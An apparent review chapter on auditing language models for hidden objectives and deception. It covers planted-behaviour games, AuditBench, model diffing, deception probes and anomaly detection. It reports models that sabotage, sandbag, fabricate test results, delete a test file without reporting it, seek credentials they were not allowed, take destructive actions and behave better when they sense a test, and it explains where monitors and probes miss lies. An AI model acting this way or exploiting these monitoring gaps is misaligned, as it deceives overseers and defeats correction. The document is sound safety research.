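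Three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams used SAE features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. Because all three could search the data, the game doesn't show how much SAEs add. The planted documents explain the objective explicitly, so an auditor who noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could search the data for "chocolate" and find the explanation. Training data would rarely contain such documents for a goal that arose by accident.

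Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to finding the objective. For example, one agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may be somewhat too high.

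In the original game, the SAE had an advantage that many auditors would lack, because its training data included the planted documents. According to Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory, that makes an SAE more likely to contain the relevant features. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues instead used a standard SAE for Llama 3.3. Two techniques that had sometimes exposed the original model, including having it write the user's next message, had already failed on their model. They then examined the 20 features with the highest total activation at the token that introduces the assistant's answer. One was active where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places.

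This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the objective when they looked for the feature. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor reading its usual description would have little reason to pick it out. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

### AuditBench

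A game with one objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

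Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the model had displayed it. In a summary of the project, they report that after this training, the models trained on conversations confessed to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%.

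The researchers therefore collected confessions and rewrote them to remove the secret. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers and others with KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give at most ten descriptions of the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of tool and target model.

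| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from a given opening, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

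The helper is a second model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and collects the target's responses. Without it, the three tools were no better than chat.

Most of the best tool's lead comes from the models trained on documents. On those, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after imitation training and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its success rate on the models trained on conversations was only about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text. This helps the agent in AuditBench but wouldn't help an auditor whose model had never been trained on such documents.

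Tools that use the model's activations gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, these five tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and rewritten answers, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 points on models trained with KTO. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. On the hardest type, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

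The design of the SAE tool may explain part of its poor result. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target model on 50 fixed prompts and recorded the 50 most active features at each token, using an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 and its published feature descriptions. A language model then discarded features about grammar or formatting and kept only tokens whose remaining features shared a clear theme. They also told it to reject features about AI systems in general or the assistant's style of communication. This filtering removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove evidence of two of the planted behaviours, flattery and growing enthusiasm.

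The tool may also miss features that only a narrow trigger activates, because its fixed prompts are about the model's aims and secrets. No activation-based tool helped the agent discover the planted behaviour of praising Anthropic researchers. Having the target write user messages helped the agent discover it in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained on conversations (both after imitation training). The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the target treats different users.

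### From a relevant feature to the right hypothesis

SAEs clearly helped with one model, which opposes AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this opposition in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations in words) and in 15 with each of two helper-based tools.

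Another model hard-codes the expected test answers when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the code as a complete solution. The SAE tool also returned relevant features for this model, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never drew the right conclusion.

Sheshadri and colleagues had a judge who knew the planted behaviour decide whether each tool's output would help someone find it. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the auditing agent, a discrepancy they call the tool-to-agent gap. It is much easier to recognize evidence for a behaviour one already knows about than to infer the behaviour from the evidence.

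The gap isn't specific to dictionaries. Automated test conversations with one model produced summaries that directly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents misread this as an attempt to please the user. Agents that read such summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty worked worse, because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agents pursued.

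In some cases, agents barely used the tool. Two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper never used it.

The programming case points to a problem with dictionaries that better reconstruction wouldn't solve. A feature's description usually names a topic or a type of text, while a planted behaviour is a rule about what the model does in certain circumstances. The description "competitive programming" could suggest many kinds of bad behaviour. To find the right one, the agent had to think of giving the model a problem with no honest solution and checking how its code passed the tests.

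An investigator could therefore use each feature to come up with prompts. For the programming feature, they could vary whether the problem is solvable, whether the tests are visible and whether anyone will review the code. The helper in AuditBench could do something similar because it accepts a hint about what to explore. But each agent had only one extra tool, so the experiments don't show whether SAE features would make good hints. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that a more capable agent might close much of the gap by itself.

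An agent can succeed by identifying the behaviour without localizing anything, so the results don't show which activations carry the variable behind that behaviour.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before the suspicious training can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this without a dictionary. They run both versions on 10,000 random web texts and calculate

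dⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

where hⱼ is the activation vector at token position j in the middle layer. They use only the first five positions of each text, and the texts have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.

The researchers interpret dⱼ in two ways. First, they insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which words become likely. Second, they add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions. For one model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, the likely words included "cat" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with dⱼ added to its activations, the same model wrote about cat coffee.

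An agent given these results identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, after at most five further exchanges with the two versions. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The rates for more detailed answers were 30% and 1% respectively, so most of the 91% consists of partial answers. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one agent gave the subject as technical cookery instruction, which would help an auditor narrow the search but not identify the false facts.

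Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along dⱼ with its value from the original model:

h′ = P h(before) + (I − P) h(after), with P = ddᵀ/‖d‖²

This is the same operation as a DAS swap, except that the replacement comes from another model rather than another input. All three models tested became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the change was overfitting. The result for the third was unclear because almost any replacement disrupted that model.

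This suggests that the SAE's success with AI regulation may have been an artifact of how the model was trained. The model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and its training against confession added conversations displaying it. If the model represented regulation even on unrelated prompts, the SAE would show features for regulation even when the auditor didn't ask about policy. Ordinary training on varied data might not leave such a clue. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

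Dictionaries can also be used to compare two models. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models' activations, and some of its features may belong to only one of them. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a new version partly because existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

An outside auditor often has no access to activations and can compare only the models' outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this on 1,000 prompts from real users. One adapts the SAE method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, running both sets of responses through a third model. The other prompts a language model to list differences between paired responses, then groups similar differences.

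The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts. Both found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so in only 3.4% of test cases. Only the language-model method found that this model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with the original model's 496. SAE hypotheses tended to be more literal. For example, when a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language-model method described tables, while the SAE method described the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them.

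Researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemma to assume that the user is female, but neither method found this assumption. Both instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and sometimes repetitive answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated the assumption in its responses to the audit prompts. More prompts about personal matters might have revealed it, but an auditor would need to suspect a similar assumption to choose them.

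### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated data into the training data of models with planted behaviours. In their experiments, adding one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces. When the amounts were equal, their agents no longer identified the subject reliably.

Later evidence makes this remedy look less dependable. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all the models showed a given habit about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder to find with activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in the other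 four.

The training method mattered far more. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of cases on average over all seven methods, but in only 10.8% when the researchers inserted it into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. The rate was 16.3% for new models that had learned the habit by imitating the outputs of the first set of models. These differences matter for ranking tools, because a tool that looks good on one set of planted models may depend on traces that another training method doesn't leave. The researchers also tried SAEs but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main comparison.

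The study's models had about a billion parameters, so larger models may give different results. But its conclusion agrees with AuditBench, where success averaged 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model and so make the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. General chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. One model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, because it had been trained only on single-word answers.

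They also examined 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the more clearly its planted behaviour appeared when they converted its activations into predicted words (correlation 0.76). This doesn't prove that losing knowledge hides the behaviour, since the training method could cause both the loss and the weaker signal. Still, a failed audit of a model damaged in this way may be weak evidence about how the tool would perform on an undamaged one.

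AuditBench had a related problem. In its first version, an average of 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Models trained on these pairs sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by scanning over 11,000 audit transcripts. They then retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the success rates above are for the corrected models. In their evaluation, every planted behaviour was more frequent than in ordinary Llama 3.3.

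### What the auditor knows in advance

The instructions for AuditBench's agent state that someone has planted a specific behaviour, and that garbled text and ordinary refusals don't count. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The agent can keep looking until something seems odd, and there is no penalty for wrong guesses. If every run ended with ten different guesses and at most one could be right, fewer than 6% of the guesses would be correct even at a 58% success rate. An auditor with ten candidates would have to test them all. This is feasible, but it requires a kind of supervised follow-up that AuditBench doesn't measure.

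AuditBench also contains no clean models, so it can't be used to measure how often audits wrongly report a hidden goal in one. This matters if hidden goals are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models have a hidden goal, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time but also wrongly reports a hidden goal in 20% of clean models. Then only about 13% of its reports would be correct.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test of Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is a good result for models that weren't trained to hide their sabotage. But two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flags half of all benign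 models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

Concealed behaviour has been harder to catch. In the game Taylor, Black and colleagues ran for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some of the ten models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the auditing team could not identify them by prompting and reading the responses. SAEs showed some promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when everyone knew which models were underperforming. Given the AuditBench results, a blind team might not have identified those models from the same features.

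*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) varies how much the auditor knows about a planted loyalty that shows only in narrow circumstances. At the lowest of five levels, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the highest they know almost everything about this one. The audits used an automated auditing agent and five prompting techniques, including direct questions and forced openings to the model's answer. They missed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model was loyal to. An auditor would also need that knowledge to write labelled examples for a supervised search of the activations, and prompting gave no clue to the name.

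## Detecting deception of a kind not foreseen

An auditor who can't name a model's hidden goal may still expect the model to lie about it. They could train a probe on kinds of lies that researchers already know how to produce, and hope that it also detects unforeseen lies. The specified variable is then "deception", which could cover many different goals. But the training examples have to be particular kinds of lies, and the probe may learn only what those have in common.

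### Training on simple lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) is an influential attempt to detect unforeseen deception. Its training data pair simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", with two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. Because the statement is the same under both instructions, the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations.

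*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in tests such as those where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. These results are impressive for a probe trained on such simple data, but the probe also flagged fiction, role-play and some completely honest answers.

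Natarajan and colleagues then tried the same method on Gemma-2 9B with ten sets of test conversations. They also rewrote the two instructions to train specialized probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The table gives AUROCs for five of the ten sets.

| Test | Standard probe | Best specialized probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in a game on instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
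| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each test after seeing the results. Even so, they averaged only 0.80 over the ten tests, compared with 0.69 for the standard probe. Probes trained on examples from each test set's own source scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain enough information to separate these lies from honest answers.

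One conversation suggests why the standard probe did so badly under pressure. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must say whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. It answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer, while a probe trained on overt lies doesn't. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe responds to departures from what the role calls for, and this role calls for a lie.

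To test whether knowing the kind of deception beforehand helps, they generated new conversations for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 kinds but was among the three best probes for only eight. They advise developers to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train probes for those. This is sensible for a known threat, but it requires someone to foresee the kind of deception.

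### Lies in the same words as honest answers

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains lies and honest answers that four open models produced. It sets each detector's threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions trigger a false alarm. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard probes were near chance at that threshold on most of the benchmark's seven datasets.

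In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually gave honest answers the higher score. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer usually scored the lies above honest answers, but it flagged none of them at the 1% threshold, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch any lies.

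Al Zami and colleagues tried to do better with role-play. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. An earlier set of characters gave a direction with an AUROC of 0.148 on the false denials. The deceptive characters in that set withheld information but never denied having it, so the researchers added four characters who falsely deny knowledge and six honest counterparts.

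The new direction ranked the false denials better, but mainly because it tracked the wording of the replies. Nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. When the researchers compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer.", the middle-layer role-play directions for Llama did no better than random directions can.

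They then built another direction from 60 questions the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. This is a good result, but the researchers specified the variable to fit lies they had already seen the other detectors miss, and an auditor facing an unforeseen lie wouldn't have that information.

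On three of the four models, the role-play direction with the added characters transferred better overall than probes trained on a single dataset. But when Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Why a probe learns the wrong direction

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the cause in a smaller experiment. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then restricted the probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen principal components of the role-play activations, still training it only on role-play. The restricted probe did almost as well on the two harder tests as probes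 trained on them directly.

Choosing those components required labelled examples from the new settings, which an auditor wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each of the top 100 components and judge whether it would generalize. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on the second insider-trading scenario, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance. An auditor could copy this way of combining labels with unsupervised components. But the gain was smallest on the test least like the training data, and the researchers didn't check whether the model uses the components.

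More encouragingly, *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on one model family also detects deception in two others, and that it transfers across languages and ways of eliciting the lie. These results are compatible with the failures above, because a lie in another language or after a differently worded prompt may still be the same kind of lie. For an auditor, a change from instructed to spontaneous lying is probably a harder test. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) studies that change and finds that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

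### Do sparse features generalize better?

A probe limited to a few SAE features might have to use the concept itself instead of accidental differences between its training examples, and so generalize better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2 9B.

The probes' training data contained harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks added. It also included requests that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The shifted test data came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were not in the training data.

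An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they did well on new examples of the same type but distinctly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a probe that used the SAE's whole reconstruction lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the shifted data, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

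Smith and colleagues gave less priority to SAE research after this and similar results elsewhere. They say the SAE may have failed because it learned harmful intent badly, or because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts in the model.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting such flaws probably also helped the ordinary probe generalize. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect them about as well.

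The near-perfect result for the ordinary probe shows that a supervised detector can work on disguises it wasn't trained on. Deception is probably harder to detect, because harmful intent is usually present in the request itself, while a lie depends on how the reply relates to what the model represents as true. SAEs don't seem to solve this problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) finds that SAE features on Gemma-2 27B were mostly as good as raw activations or slightly worse at detecting deception. The main exception was lies told under pressure about harmful topics, where SAE features improved some probes.

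### Features described as "deception"

An investigator without labelled lies could instead search a dictionary's feature descriptions for "deception" and monitor the matching features. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game in which the model secretly leads one team and has to say which team it is on. Lying helps it win, and all 38 models they tested lied at least once.

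DeLeeuw and colleagues used a public dictionary of features for Google's Gemma models to examine lies, and found that features described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of them. Of the features they expected to respond, only one for secrecy did so reliably. They also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model went on lying, though turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The samples were small, at 2 to 30 games per model, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

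One possible explanation is that these features represent deception as a topic rather than the act of deceiving. A news story about a betrayal can be truthful, and a model can lie about its team in text that never mentions deception. Automatic descriptions of the features would not reveal the difference.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the descriptions. In insider-trading scenarios, overall SAE activity clearly separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so the separation may reflect trading rather than dishonesty.

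Some features seem to correlate with whether a model has been instructed to lie. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares activations under truthful and deceptive instructions and finds a few features that are almost always on in one case and off in the other. Because the method selects features by their activity, it can find ones that a search of feature descriptions would miss, but it still requires examples of the kind of lie in question.

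### Flagging an unusual internal state

Anomaly detection needs no examples of deception at all. The investigator records activations on a reference set of trusted inputs, then flags any new activation vector x that differs too much from them. A standard measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average reference vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together.

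For example, suppose one coordinate tracks how easily the model can recall an answer and another tracks whether it goes on to give that answer. In the reference set, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both are 1.5 on a new input, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean, D², is about 2.4. If the model falsely denies knowing the answer, so that the first is 1.5 and the second is −1.5, D² is 45, although neither value is unusual by itself. The method would flag this denial even though no one had specified denials as a target.

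The first assumption is that the reference set doesn't contain the behaviour. If a hidden goal affects the model throughout the trusted data, its effects will count as normal.

The method also assumes that the behaviour changes the activations by more than they ordinarily vary. With 4,000 normally distributed coordinates, D² averages 4,000 and has a standard deviation of about 89, so the extra 43 from the false denial would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The investigator could measure fewer coordinates, but choosing them well requires some idea of what to look for.

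Finally, the investigator has to tell deception from other unusual events. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, and a detector flags all 10 along with 1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 1,000 honest conversations, many perhaps because they use a rare language or an odd format. Someone would then have to work out what made each flagged conversation unusual, which is the discovery problem again.

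The evidence on similar problems is discouraging, since the methods that Canavan and colleagues trained almost entirely on safe computer commands did poorly at detecting malicious ones.

### Unexpected findings in system cards

*System Card* (2026), Anthropic's April report on how it tested Claude Mythos Preview, describes a search of training transcripts that started from a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking (gaming the score for a task) and distress. Researchers found SAE features for these concepts and added other features they had noticed in earlier investigations. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped and filtered the results, and people read the most worrying groups.

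Every feature had a name, so this isn't anomaly detection, but a flag sometimes led the researchers to something the name didn't suggest. For example, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model planned to empty some files it was supposed to delete. The researchers found that a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files.

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reported that a probe for "feeling bored" had flagged a transcript in which the model found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and used it without telling the user. Many probes were running on most of the training transcripts, so a match like this could easily be a coincidence. It was a useful reason to read the transcript, but it is hardly evidence that anything like boredom leads to cheating.

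Anthropic ran a stronger causal test of another surprising result, this one about destructive actions such as deleting files without permission. The researchers took real transcripts from internal use of Mythos Preview, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let the model continue while they steered it with many candidate directions. Directions for calm emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, the calm directions also tended to be more active before destructive actions. Anthropic calls the result somewhat unexpected, and few auditors would have listed calmness as a warning sign. However, the researchers started from transcripts in which they had already found the destructive behaviour.

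The same experiments show why an active feature can be hard to interpret. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, and a feature for unsafe code was active. Turning the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. An alarm based on this feature might therefore mean that the model is about to break a rule or about to stop.

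### Unspoken awareness of tests

Researchers were already looking for signs that Mythos Preview represented a conversation as a test without mentioning it. They used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, applying it just before each of the model's replies. In simulated audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding work at Anthropic.

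These figures alone don't show that the model uses the information. Simulated audits often look like tests, so the tool might describe them as tests through text inversion, even if the model didn't use that information. Bauer and colleagues found that text inversion was a problem with activation oracles.

The researchers therefore also intervened, using matched prompts to find directions for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed, then steering an early version of the model away from each. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, and cooperation with misuse rose most. Steering with directions for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving, had smaller effects or no clear effect. This is good evidence that representing a situation as a test made the model behave somewhat better, and that the audits therefore slightly overstated how well it would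 behave elsewhere.

The researchers also saw a related phenomenon in training that they had not causally tested by April. The model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, and it added an unused variable stating that it had used none. The written descriptions repeatedly referred to fooling an automated grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. In a similar case, the model deleted a test file and didn't report it, but no SAE feature for awareness of graders was active. Anthropic suspects that the dictionary was too small to contain such a feature. By June, Anthropic had steered Claude Mythos 5 against awareness of graders and found that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

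Anthropic also runs a more open-ended search, in which a Claude-based investigator looks for places where the descriptions differ from what the model has said or go beyond it. In the search for the September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the investigator found, for example, that the model had reported test results for a browser game as if it had run the tests, while the descriptions indicated that it was inventing them. The investigator didn't need a list of variables, but it worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The evidence consists of descriptions and human review, without interventions. In the browser-game case, the model had no way to run code, so a careful reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript alone.

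### What the label "deception" can cover

A deception probe can detect an unforeseen lie, even one with a new motive, if the model represents it in much the same way as the lies in the probe's training data. A probe trained on statements about whales detected concealed insider trading, so it might also detect a lie that protects a goal nobody has thought of.

The probe has less to detect when a model misleads people without asserting anything it represents as false. The model might leave out a fact or choose true statements that give the wrong impression. Al Zami and colleagues cite the possibility that a model switches to a character who really is ignorant, and so deceives the user although no character lies. A hidden goal may not require deception, since a model can favour one company's products for months before anyone asks it why.

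Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining probes for several kinds of deception. If 16 probes each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 15% of honest answers. Many of their probes gave similar scores, so the real figure would probably be lower, but similar probes also add less coverage.

Monitoring a model for longer helps only with the kinds of lie that a probe can detect. If a probe catches 47% of lies of some kind and its misses are independent, it has about a 4% chance of missing five in a row. If a probe systematically scores false denials lower than honest ones, as the standard probe for Llama did, the model can repeat the false denials indefinitely without raising an alarm.
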